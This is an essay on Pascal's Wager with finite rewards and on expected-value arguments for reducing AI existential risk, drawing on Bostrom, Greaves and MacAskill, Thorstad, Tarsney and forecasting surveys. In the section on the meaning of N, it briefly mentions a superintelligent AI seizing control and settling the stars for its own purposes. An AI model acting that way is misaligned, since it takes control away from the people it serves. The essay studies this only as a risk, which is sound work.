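# Pascal's Wager with finite stakes and the expected-value case for reducing AI risk

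## What changes when Pascal's reward is finite?

Pascal's Wager is an argument for believing in God, or at least for trying to, based on what a person stands to gain rather than on evidence that God exists. It comes from the French mathematician Blaise Pascal's notes, published as the *Pensées* in 1670, eight years after his death. Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to live either as if God exists or as if he doesn't. A believer gives up something finite and may gain an infinite reward, so belief, he argued, is the better bet even for someone who thinks God's existence unlikely.

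Part of the case for reducing AI risk resembles Pascal's Wager. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity or permanently and drastically limits what it could become. If AI caused one, the loss would include every life that might have come later, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that there could be astronomically many. Even a slight reduction in the chance of catastrophe could then be worth more than a large and certain good today. Bostrom's numbers are finite, whereas Pascal's reward is infinite, and this difference matters to the objection that the AI argument repeats the Wager's faults. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003), the philosopher Alan Hájek showed that Pascal's argument is invalid with an infinite reward but valid with a finite one that is large enough.

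### The Wager as a decision problem

The Wager turns on expected utility. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, a chapter of *A Companion to Pascal* (2026), explain the idea with a small bet. A coin comes up heads and the bettor receives $10, or it comes up tails and the bettor pays $1. For someone who values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of

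(½ × 10) + (½ × −1) = 4.5

and declining it has an expected utility of 0. No single toss ever pays 4.5. The figure serves to rank the options, and expected utility theory requires a rational person to choose the option that ranks highest.

Hájek puts Pascal's reasoning into the same form, with three premises:

1. Rationality requires a person to give God's existence a positive probability.
2. The utilities of the four possible outcomes are those in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers.
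3. Rationality requires the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

To "wager for God" is to adopt, and keep until death, a way of life that fosters belief, since few people can believe at will. Let p be the probability that someone gives to God's existence. Wagering for God then has an expected utility of (∞ × p) + f₂(1 − p), which is infinite. Wagering against God has an expected utility of f₁p + f₃(1 − p), which is finite. Pascal concludes that rationality requires everyone to wager for God, and the conclusion is the same whether p is one in two or one in a trillion.

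### Why the conclusion does not follow

Most critics have disputed the premises. Diderot, for instance, remarked that an imam could reason the same way. Hájek grants all three premises but denies that the conclusion follows, developing a point that Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made in the 1980s.

Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinite. The same is true of a plan to wager for God only if a die lands six or, in an example from Hájek and Jackson, only if one's ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets. Decision theorists call plans that use a chance device to choose between acts mixed strategies. All of these plans have the same expected utility as wagering outright, so nothing in Pascal's premises favours wagering outright.

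The tie also extends beyond coins and dice. Someone who ignores the Wager and goes out for a beer has some chance of ending up a believer anyway, and so does a practising devil worshipper. Any positive chance multiplied by infinity is infinite, so it doesn't matter how small that chance is, just as it didn't matter how small the probability of God's existence was. On Pascal's assumptions, every act therefore has the same expected utility, and decision theory can't be used to choose between acts.

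One could answer that the second premise is wrong because the decision table omits mixed acts. Hájek replies that decision tables by convention list only the pure acts and take their mixtures to be available too. He adds that the choice of diagnosis may not matter much, since the argument is unsound either way. Another answer is to add a premise. George Schlesinger proposed that among acts with infinite expected utility one should choose the act most likely to win the prize, which rules out the coin and the die. This principle is plausible, but Pascal did not use it, so adding it makes the argument different from his.

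Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends Pascal without adding a premise. He observed that a person who tosses the coin and gets tails is still an unbeliever facing the Wager, with the same reason to toss again. Heads will come up eventually with probability 1, so the person may as well wager for God now. Robertson answered with a series of dice that gain sides at every throw (four, then nine, then sixteen), for which the chance of ever wagering is only one half. Kenny Easwaran and Monton replied with an idealised agent who can throw uncountably many times. Hájek follows this exchange in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. Monton's defence still leaves the wider tie in place. He concedes that it covers only people who can believe or disbelieve at will, and those who might come to believe without trying, such as the beer drinker, already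 have an infinite expected utility. He also concedes that his reply doesn't rule out a plan to put off belief for fifty years, since its expected utility is infinite as well.

### The finite wager

Hájek sets two requirements for any repair of Pascal's argument, and Pascal's own infinite reward meets only the first. The first, overriding utility, is that salvation must be worth enough to outweigh every other utility in the calculation, whatever exact probability someone gives to God's existence. Without this, the repaired argument would no longer be in Pascal's spirit. The second, distinguishable expectations, is that wagering outright must have a higher expected utility than any mixed strategy, and that expected utility must fall as the chance of ending up wagering for God falls.

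Three of his four repairs still involve infinity. One uses an infinite utility drawn from the surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. Another uses a two-part utility in which any heavenly gain outranks any earthly one. A third uses the long-run average utility of a finite pleasure that lasts forever. The fourth does not involve infinity.

It begins with the audience. Take all the people who ever have lived or will live and who give God's existence a positive probability. (Hájek leaves out people whose probability is infinitesimal, that is, above zero but smaller than every positive real number.) This group is enormous, but it is finite, because the human race will not last forever, and a finite set of positive numbers has a smallest member. Call that smallest probability p_min. It belongs to the most sceptical person in the group, Pascal's hardest sell.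 Now replace ∞ in the table with a finite utility f, and choose f large enough to satisfy

f × p_min + f₂(1 − p_min) > f₁ × p_min + f₃(1 − p_min).

Wagering for God is then the better bet even for the person in the group who thinks God's existence least likely. Everyone else assigns the large reward a higher probability, so it is the better bet for them too. Hájek would include someone who puts the probability at one in a googolplex (a one followed by a googol of zeros), if there ever is such a person. The required f would be enormous but still finite.

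When the reward is finite, mixed strategies no longer tie with wagering for God outright. A strategy that leads to wagering for God with probability q has an expected utility of q times that of wagering for, plus (1 − q) times that of wagering against. Both of those expected utilities are now finite and the first is larger, so the total rises with q and is highest when q is 1. Halving a finite reward f makes it smaller, which removes the tie that arose because half of ∞ is still ∞.

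Hájek mentions a break-even point for the reward, the value of f at which the two acts have equal expected utility. The same equation has a solution for the probability. Setting the two sides equal,

f × p + f₂(1 − p) = f₁ × p + f₃(1 − p),

and collecting terms gives

(f − f₁) × p = (f₃ − f₂) × (1 − p),

so that the break-even probability is

p* = (f₃ − f₂) / ((f − f₁) + (f₃ − f₂)).

A person who wagers for God gains f − f₁ if God exists and loses f₃ − f₂ if God does not. At break-even, the odds that God exists equal the loss divided by the gain. Pascal wrote something similar about gambling, that the ratio of the stake to the possible gain should equal the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek derives the expected-utility formula for the fair price of a gamble from that remark.

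If a religious life is at least as good as a secular one even when God does not exist, wagering on God risks no loss and has the higher expected value at any positive probability that God exists. William James and Jeff Jordan both made this argument, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager*. If a religious life is worse when God does not exist, the break-even probability p* is above zero, and someone who thinks the probability of God's existence is below p* should wager against God.

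Suppose, for example, that a person who wagers against God gets 0 either way (f₁ = f₃ = 0), and a person who wagers for a God who does not exist loses one unit (f₂ = −1). The formula then reduces to p* = 1/(f + 1). With a reward of one billion units (f = 10⁹), the break-even probability is just below one in a billion. The table gives the expected utilities for two people, one who puts the probability of God's existence at one in a million and one who puts it at one in ten billion.

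| Strategy | Probability of one in a million | Probability of one in ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 999 | −0.9 |
| Wager for God if a coin lands heads | 499.5 | −0.45 |
| Wager for God if a die lands six | 166.5 | −0.15 |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 |

The first person should wager for God. Letting a coin decide is worse, and letting a die decide is worse still. For the second person the ranking is reversed, because a one-in-ten-billion chance of the same billion-unit reward is worth only a tenth of a unit, and wagering means giving up nearly one unit.

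### Hájek's own objection

Hájek still does not accept the finite wager on Pascal's behalf, and his objection is theological. Pascal thought of salvation as the best thing possible, and wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing to it. But if salvation is worth a finite f, a reward of f + 1 would be better, and other finite rewards could exceed f by any factor. Salvation would then be nowhere near the best thing possible, and it is hard to see why God would have chosen f in particular. Hájek considers the reply that human beings may have a saturation point, beyond which further reward makes no difference to them. He finds that this only raises the question of why God did not create people with a higher saturation point.

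Hájek draws a dilemma from this for every version of the Wager. If the utility of salvation stays the same when added to or multiplied by a probability, as ∞ does, then the mixed strategies tie and the argument is invalid. If it changes under both operations, as f does, then salvation could be better than it is. Pascal needs a utility that addition cannot increase but that multiplying by a probability reduces, and he sees no prospect of finding one.

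Other philosophers have tried to avoid this dilemma. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, accepts it for anyone who gives each outcome a single utility, and tries to avoid it by using ratios of utilities instead. Michael Rota suggests that salvation may be the best thing possible for humans as they actually are. Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers would rather give up the claim that salvation is the best thing possible than the claim that a 0.9 chance of it is better than a 0.1 chance. Hájek and Jackson point out that this last kind of reply raises the question of how much of Pascal's own view a defender of the Wager has to keep.

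Unlike Pascal, someone who argues from the size of the human future doesn't need to assume that the outcome at stake is the best possible one. Suppose that a trillion people will live if humanity avoids a catastrophe. Two trillion equally good lives might be better still, but the reason to protect the first trillion would be just as strong. Defenders of this argument can therefore accept a finite reward, the second side of Hájek's dilemma, without giving up any of their premises. This gives them a valid form of argument, in which a larger chance of protecting the future is worth more than a smaller one.

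### Which comes first, the reward or the probabilities?

One step in the finite wager does not carry over so easily. Hájek can say that the exact probabilities do not matter because he chooses f after he has them. In his description, Pascal held the utilities fixed and "solved for" the people who should wager, whereas the finite wager starts with a given group of people and finds a utility that will move them all. A large enough reward exists for any finite group of sceptics, but no finite reward is large enough for every possible sceptic. Each choice of f gives a p* above zero (so long as wagering means giving something up), and a person could always have a probability below that.

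Often nobody can choose f. The number of people who will live if humanity survives depends on physics, biology and what those people decide to do, and no one can raise it to persuade a sceptic. Such facts fix f, and therefore p*, so the verdict depends on whether p is greater than p*. To answer the sceptic in the example, who puts the probability at one in ten billion, Hájek would raise the reward from one billion units to something over ten billion. An advocate who cannot choose f has to argue that the sceptic's probability is too low or that the true stakes are larger than a billion units. The argument therefore needs the further premise that p is greater than p*, which can be false.

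This follows from how Hájek builds the finite wager. He does not raise it as an objection, and for his purpose it is not one, because he wants to know whether some valid version of Pascal's argument exists, and he says that any sufficiently large f will do. The same difference does seem to lie behind his disagreement, in a footnote, with Jeff Jordan. In *Pascal's wager revisited* (1998), Jordan had already advised Pascal's followers to drop infinite utility and rely on a finite version, though he thought it would not work for the most confident third or so of atheists. Hájek says he cannot see why, since Jordan never says how much salvation is worth. The argument can be made to work for any atheist with a positive, non-infinitesimal probability if one may pick the utility to suit the audience, but Jordan may well be right if salvation has some definite and more modest value.

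Hájek and Jackson keep the original order when they restate the finite wager. They write that Pascal's argument is for people like us and succeeds if it works for every rational member of its potential audience. Because that audience is finite, there is a smallest positive probability that any member assigns to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward f makes the wager work even at that probability. They also count it as an advantage that a finite reward satisfies the continuity axiom of standard decision theory. Under this axiom, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Infinite salvation violates the axiom, because any positive chance of salvation is better than a sure dollar and zero chance is worth nothing, so no gamble is exactly as good as the dollar. With a finite reward, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10⁹ units, with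 nothing otherwise, is worth exactly one unit.

Standard decision theory can handle a finite reward because the reward's size trades off against its probability in the ordinary way, which also means that a small enough probability can cancel the reward. Two people who agree that the stakes are a billion units should act differently if one puts the chance at one in a million and the other at one in ten billion, and neither need have made a mistake about expected utility.

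## How large are the stakes in the case for reducing AI risk?

An advocate who cannot choose the size of the reward has to estimate it. Nick Bostrom made the best-known attempt in 2003, in an argument about what he called astronomical waste. Stars are burning now whose energy an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives, so every century in which nobody settles them costs a great many possible lives. Bostrom counted these for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He put the number of stars at about 10¹³. A computer built around one star, using technology that researchers have at least outlined, might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. That makes room for

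10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated minds at once. If each lives for about a century, then each century of delay costs 10³⁸ potential lives. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom offered a second estimate with 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star. On that estimate the loss is still more than 10¹³ potential lives, or ten trillion, for every second of delay.

### Safety, speed and saving lives now

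These numbers look like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom drew a different lesson, because an existential catastrophe would lose the whole future and a delay loses only a slice of it. Suppose that a settled universe would last T years and produce lives worth w each year. A delay of d years then costs w × d, while cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains 0.01 × w × T. The two are equal when

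d = 0.01 × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If the time at stake, T, is one billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years".

This result depends only on how long the future lasts, not on its population, which was estimated from the number of stars. Safety beats speed by the same margin whether the supercluster would hold 10³⁸ people or ten thousand.

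The number of future lives at stake, N, matters when the alternative to reducing AI risk is saving lives today. An effort that lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ saves Δ × N lives in expectation. A health programme that saves 1,000 people for the same money is better whenever N is below 1,000/Δ. If Δ is one in a billion, the break-even N is a trillion lives. N plays the same role here as the finite reward in Hájek's version of the Wager, and an argument for putting AI risk ahead of malaria requires a large N.

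The case for astronomical stakes also assumes that future lives count morally. Bostrom considered utilitarians who care only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. For them, extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss he placed in the same range as poverty and disease. On this view, the stakes become astronomical only if some people alive today survive long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, which he thought should be given a probability of at least 1%. But then it also matters how soon settlement happens, because people will die before it does.

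In 2013 Bostrom compared reducing existential risk with saving lives now. In his cautious scenario, one billion people live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives.

A second calculation in the same paper starts from 10⁵² lives, his estimate for a technologically mature civilisation, and gives that estimate only a 1% chance of being right. He then asks what it is worth to reduce risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The printed answer is a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. Readers who repeated the sum got

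10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰,

so the printed figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. The slip runs against Bostrom's own case, and either number is far larger than the population of the Earth, so his verdict stands. It does show how little work the exact figure does once the exponents are this large.

### Why the largest scenario dominates

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. They use Toby Newberry's estimates of how many people might live if civilisation stays on Earth, fills the Solar System or spreads across the Milky Way, with and without digital minds.

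| Scenario | Future lives, biological only | Future lives, with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The expected number of lives is an average over such scenarios, so it can be very different from a best guess. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves it, while a small chance of a much larger future can multiply it many times over. If someone gives a probability of 0.01% to biological humans filling the Milky Way, that scenario alone adds 10³² lives to the expected total, and how the other 99.99% is divided among the smaller scenarios hardly matters.

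Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is an average of 10²⁴ future lives, and they believe any reasonable figure is at least as high. A probability of one in 10²¹ for the digital Milky Way would be enough to produce that average by itself. Because they accept that some readers will distrust an average that depends on such remote possibilities, they also give a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate requires giving zero probability to both space settlement and digital minds. They don't believe it, but include it as a stress test.

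Which of the three estimates is used can change which intervention looks better. They calculate that spending $100 on preventing pandemics would add 200 million future lives on the main estimate, 200 on the low one and 0.02 on the restricted one. Spending the same amount on malaria nets would save 0.025 lives. Pandemic prevention beats nets by a wide margin on the first two estimates and narrowly loses on the third, while AI safety beats nets on all three by their figures.

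AI also complicates the meaning of N, because a catastrophe caused by AI need not leave the future empty. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a superintelligent system that seized control might settle the stars for its own purposes and create vast numbers of AI workers, whose welfare may matter morally. The loss would then be the difference in value between that future and the one that would otherwise have happened. If that future contained just as many lives, but they were half as good on average, half of the value would be lost.

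### An infinite AI wager

Every estimate so far is finite. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben considers infinite stakes. He reasons that if AI destroyed humanity, the loss would be infinite, and any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, which seems to rule out building advanced AI. But humanity might also die out because it lacked an AI that could have saved it, and this loss would be infinite too. Leben concludes that the two losses cancel, so the finite benefits of AI decide the matter in favour of building it.

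Infinite losses raise the same problem that mixed strategies raise for Pascal, with the sign reversed: any option with some chance of catastrophe has an expected value of minus infinity. The argument against AI therefore works only if refusing to build it removes every plausible chance of catastrophe. If some chance remains, refusing and building tie at minus infinity, and a treaty that cut the chance from one in two to one in ten would not improve the expected value. Leben's second loss guarantees this tie because it gives both options a plausible chance of infinite loss, and adding a finite benefit to either cannot break it. If the losses were finite, one could compare how likely each catastrophe is and how much each option changes the odds, and the expected losses would be equal only by coincidence.

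### A future that stays dangerous

Multiplying Δ by N treats the future as a prize that humanity collects once it gets past the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that there will be other dangers. In *High risk, low reward* he starts from a simple model, due to the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value v, the chance of extinction is the same in every century (call it h), and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity survives i centuries with probability (1 − h)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

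v × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …] = v × (1 − h)/h.

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, but if it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that some effort removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × h. If humanity does survive, it has this century's value plus the expected value of the later centuries, v + v(1 − h)/h, which simplifies to v/h. The effort is therefore worth

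(f × h) × (v/h) = f × v.

In this model, the value of the effort doesn't depend on the level of risk, h. A higher h gives the effort more risk to remove but also shortens the future it protects, and these two effects offset each other exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century.

This result is awkward for people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad finds that some obvious repairs do not help them much. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century's value. If value grows with the square of that distance, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value. Cutting risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of the present century's value.

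The ceiling is still high by ordinary standards. With ten billion lives per century, removing a millionth of this century's risk is worth 10,000 lives. Saving that many people with malaria nets would cost $40 million, at the $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill quote. On the simple model, then, the size of the future no longer settles whether AI safety work is more cost-effective than malaria nets, because that depends on whether it can remove a millionth of the risk for less than $40 million.

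In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies the same reasoning to published estimates, starting with Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸. This reduction is larger than it sounds because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20%.

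The second mistake is to ignore the risks that remain after dealing with a particular threat. When Thorstad includes these risks, the expected number of future lives falls steeply.

| Scenario | Published figure | 20% risk per century | 1% risk per century | 0.1% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
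| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

The number in the last row still looks astronomical, but only because Thorstad generously spreads the galaxy's population evenly over time, as if the galaxy were full from the first century. Reaching the galaxy's far side would take hundreds of centuries even at the speed of light, and at 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving 500 centuries is less than one in 10⁴⁸.

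His third complaint is that these figures measure how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold, whereas demographers estimate how many will be born. Fertility is falling almost everywhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66 births per woman, no more than twenty to thirty billion people will be born in the future. With thirty billion lives at stake, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth 300 lives instead of a hundred million. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in those models. One of their reasons, as Thorstad reports it, is that if the future population is this small, a war or famine could reduce it by at least a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. However, projections of human fertility don't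 cover the digital minds that someone might create, and the largest estimates depend on those.

### The reply from falling risk

In Thorstad's simple model, risk never falls. Many of the people he criticises believe that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, and that risk will drop sharply if humanity survives it. Thorstad models this too. Suppose that risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. If the later risk is 0.01%, the same reduction is worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value falls back to a tenth of a century in both cases, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. The value is therefore astronomical only if the dangerous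 period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good grounds for expecting both. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they do not explain how wisdom would cut risk a thousandfold. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies gain less from further consumption and so spend more on safety, until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the worst risks come from technology. He also objects that it assumes societies allocate their resources optimally, even though safety benefits every country and each would prefer to let the others pay for it.

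In a footnote, he leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. He says the question is too large for one paper. That is reasonable, but this argument is the most important one to address when assessing AI risk.

Defenders of astronomical stakes need to show only that risk has some real chance of falling. A reader of Thorstad's blog version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, worked through an example with Bostrom's one billion people. Risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and one in a million per century after that, which gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ expected lives. The reader valued removing one part in a hundred million of this century's risk at about 1.4 million lives, though the model they described gives closer to 390,000. Someone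 with only 5% confidence in this falling-risk model should still value the reduction at about 19,000 lives. Under Thorstad's simple model, which assumes constant risk, it is worth ten. So a person who is 95% sure that risk is constant still gets almost all of the expected value from the other 5%.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that the stakes remain very large even after allowing for Thorstad's objections. If there is a 10% chance that risk can ever fall to about zero, and a 10% chance that humanity gets that far after escaping the present threat, the objections divide the stakes by a hundred, which makes little difference to a number like 10⁵². Very large futures would stop dominating the expected value only if their probability fell at least as fast as their size grew. The post argues that nobody can be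 certain of that, and that any doubt is enough for those futures to keep dominating.

This seems right as a point about averages, so Thorstad's models alone cannot reduce the expected stakes to an ordinary size. But one reader of the post observed that the argument now needs AI to be both dangerous enough to destroy humanity and, in good hands, able to remove almost every other danger, and that people who doubt the second claim have less reason to accept the conclusion. Another noted that real offers tend to become less credible as they get larger. The post also claims that the expected value of the future is probably infinite, and a commenter answered that every other choice must then have infinite expected value too. This is Hájek's objection to Pascal again, and it counts against the infinite claim but not the finite one.

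### Does our influence last?

Even if the future is enormous, what people do now may make little difference to it. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds a model to test this worry, mostly using numbers unfavourable to longtermism. In the model, $1 million given as cash to people in extreme poverty produces about 3,000 years of healthy life. The same sum spent on reducing existential risk raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney gets this figure by assuming that all human labour over that period could raise the chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour.

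After the thousand years, events that the donor cannot influence may wipe out the benefit. A later catastrophe might destroy the humanity that the donor helped to save. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place, so that saving it made less difference than it seemed. If such events occur at an average rate of λ per year, the donor's influence survives for t years with probability e^(−λt). The value of the donation is

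Δ × ∫ [a + b × n(t)] × e^(−λt) dt,

where Δ is the change in the chance of survival, a is the value produced on Earth each year, b is the value produced each year around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t.

If humanity never leaves Earth, n(t) is zero and the formula reduces to roughly Δ × a/λ. Tarsney sets a at six billion years of healthy life per year, about what humanity produces today, so the donation beats the cash transfers only if λ is below about four in a hundred million per year, a threshold he calls extremely demanding. If humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars grows roughly with the cube of time, and the threshold rises to 0.000182 per year, or about 1.8% per century, which is much easier to meet, though hardly certain to be met.

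The threshold depends heavily on the pace of settlement. In a later version of the model, it is about 1.3% per century. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad reruns that version assuming that each new colony needs a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, and the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

Tarsney's thresholds come from single best guesses, and he thinks relying on those alone is a mistake. He gives interstellar settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance. If it happens, he gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that λ is one in a million or less, a one-in-a-hundred chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light, and a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports vast numbers of simulated minds. Together, these probabilities are enough to make the longtermist donation worth at least 14 billion times as much as the cash transfers.

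Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives the worry about prediction for someone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minute probabilities. But on some plausible views of the world, the donation's advantage comes entirely from a chain of assumptions with a joint probability of perhaps 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and he thinks there are reasonable grounds to worry that this takes expected-value reasoning to a fanatical extreme. A more optimistic donor, who thinks that $1 million can change the odds of survival by 10⁻⁷ and that settlement and long-term stability are each more likely than not, would be relying on a probability closer to 10⁻⁸.

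## How far does the verdict depend on the probability estimates?

Tarsney's cautious and optimistic donors differ by a factor of five million in their estimates of how much $1 million can improve humanity's odds of survival. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the corresponding improvement from efforts to reduce AI risk by multiplying the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe if nobody does more to prevent it (p) by the fraction of that probability that an effort would remove (r).

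In the 2021 version of their paper they put p at 0.1% over the coming century. They call this highly conservative, because the expert judgments they cite mostly lie between 1% and 10%. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, which makes r 1%. The difference made is then

0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000. Even on their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, $1 billion saves a billion lives in expectation, which is 100 lives for every $100, against 0.025 for malaria nets.

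The same $1 billion spent on nets saves 250,000 people. AI safety is therefore the better use of the money when

N × p × r > 250,000,

where N is the number of lives at stake. This is a break-even condition like the one for the finite wager, and readers can put their own estimates into it.

| Assumptions | N | p | r | Lives saved per $1 billion | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ | 0.1% | 1% | 1 billion | 4,000 times as many |
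| Their sceptical case | 10¹⁴ | 0.001% | 0.001% | 10,000 | one twenty-fifth |
| Sceptical case with a higher p | 10¹⁴ | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1 million | 4 times as many |
| Thirty billion future lives | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 1% | 300,000 | 1.2 times as many |
| People alive today | 8 × 10⁹ | 0.1% | 1% | 80,000 | about a third |
| People alive today, with a higher p | 8 × 10⁹ | 5% | 1% | 4 million | 16 times as many |

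The last two rows assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone.

### Are the sceptic's numbers unreasonable?

Greaves and MacAskill construct the sceptical case themselves, in answer to the charge that they are only reporting their own guesses. On the sceptic's estimates, AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than nets do. They accept that nobody has a watertight argument against someone who holds such estimates. They still think the estimates are unreasonable, because N, p and r must all be very low at once. Raising only p, to 0.1%, makes AI safety four times as good as nets, and raising only r, to 1%, makes it forty times as good.

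Vaden Masrani complained in *Against longtermism*, a response to an earlier draft, that "fiddling with the numbers" would let someone use this reasoning to take funding from any charitable cause. The complaint is fairest for r. Greaves and MacAskill can cite surveys in support of p, but they say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they list such numbers among the weakest points of their case. Calling the combination unreasonable does not explain why $1 billion should remove 1% of the risk rather than a thousandth of that.

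The value of r also depends on how much others are already spending. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, they knew of only one major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. Another $1 billion would have transformed the field. They expect returns to diminish as spending grows, so the same sum would reduce the risk by less in a field that already had billions. Applying a 2021 estimate of r to a donation today therefore requires a new argument.

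Defenders of the case for the far future can also reply that if no existing project passes the test, a society could pay for research to find a better one, or save its money until one appears. The case then fails on these grounds only if every option, now and later, makes a negligible difference. This makes it likely that some option passes, though a donor still has to work out which one.

The three factors are also not independent. In the simple model of *High risk, low reward*, a higher p goes with a smaller N, so someone who raises p to 5% can't always keep N at 10¹⁴.

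### Current estimates of p

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question did not specify a time frame. The middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

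Other estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In late 2022 it held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (trained forecasters with strong records) spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the results for extinction by 2100. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and described the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Its most recent figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from an expert panel it surveyed in May and June 2026.

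| Group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%, three-quarters at or below 1% |
| "Concerned" experts in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
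| "Sceptical" members of the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Same | Median 10% |

The 2026 figures don't measure p directly, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population and could also lose control of its future without mass deaths. But they show how much the answer depends on the pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

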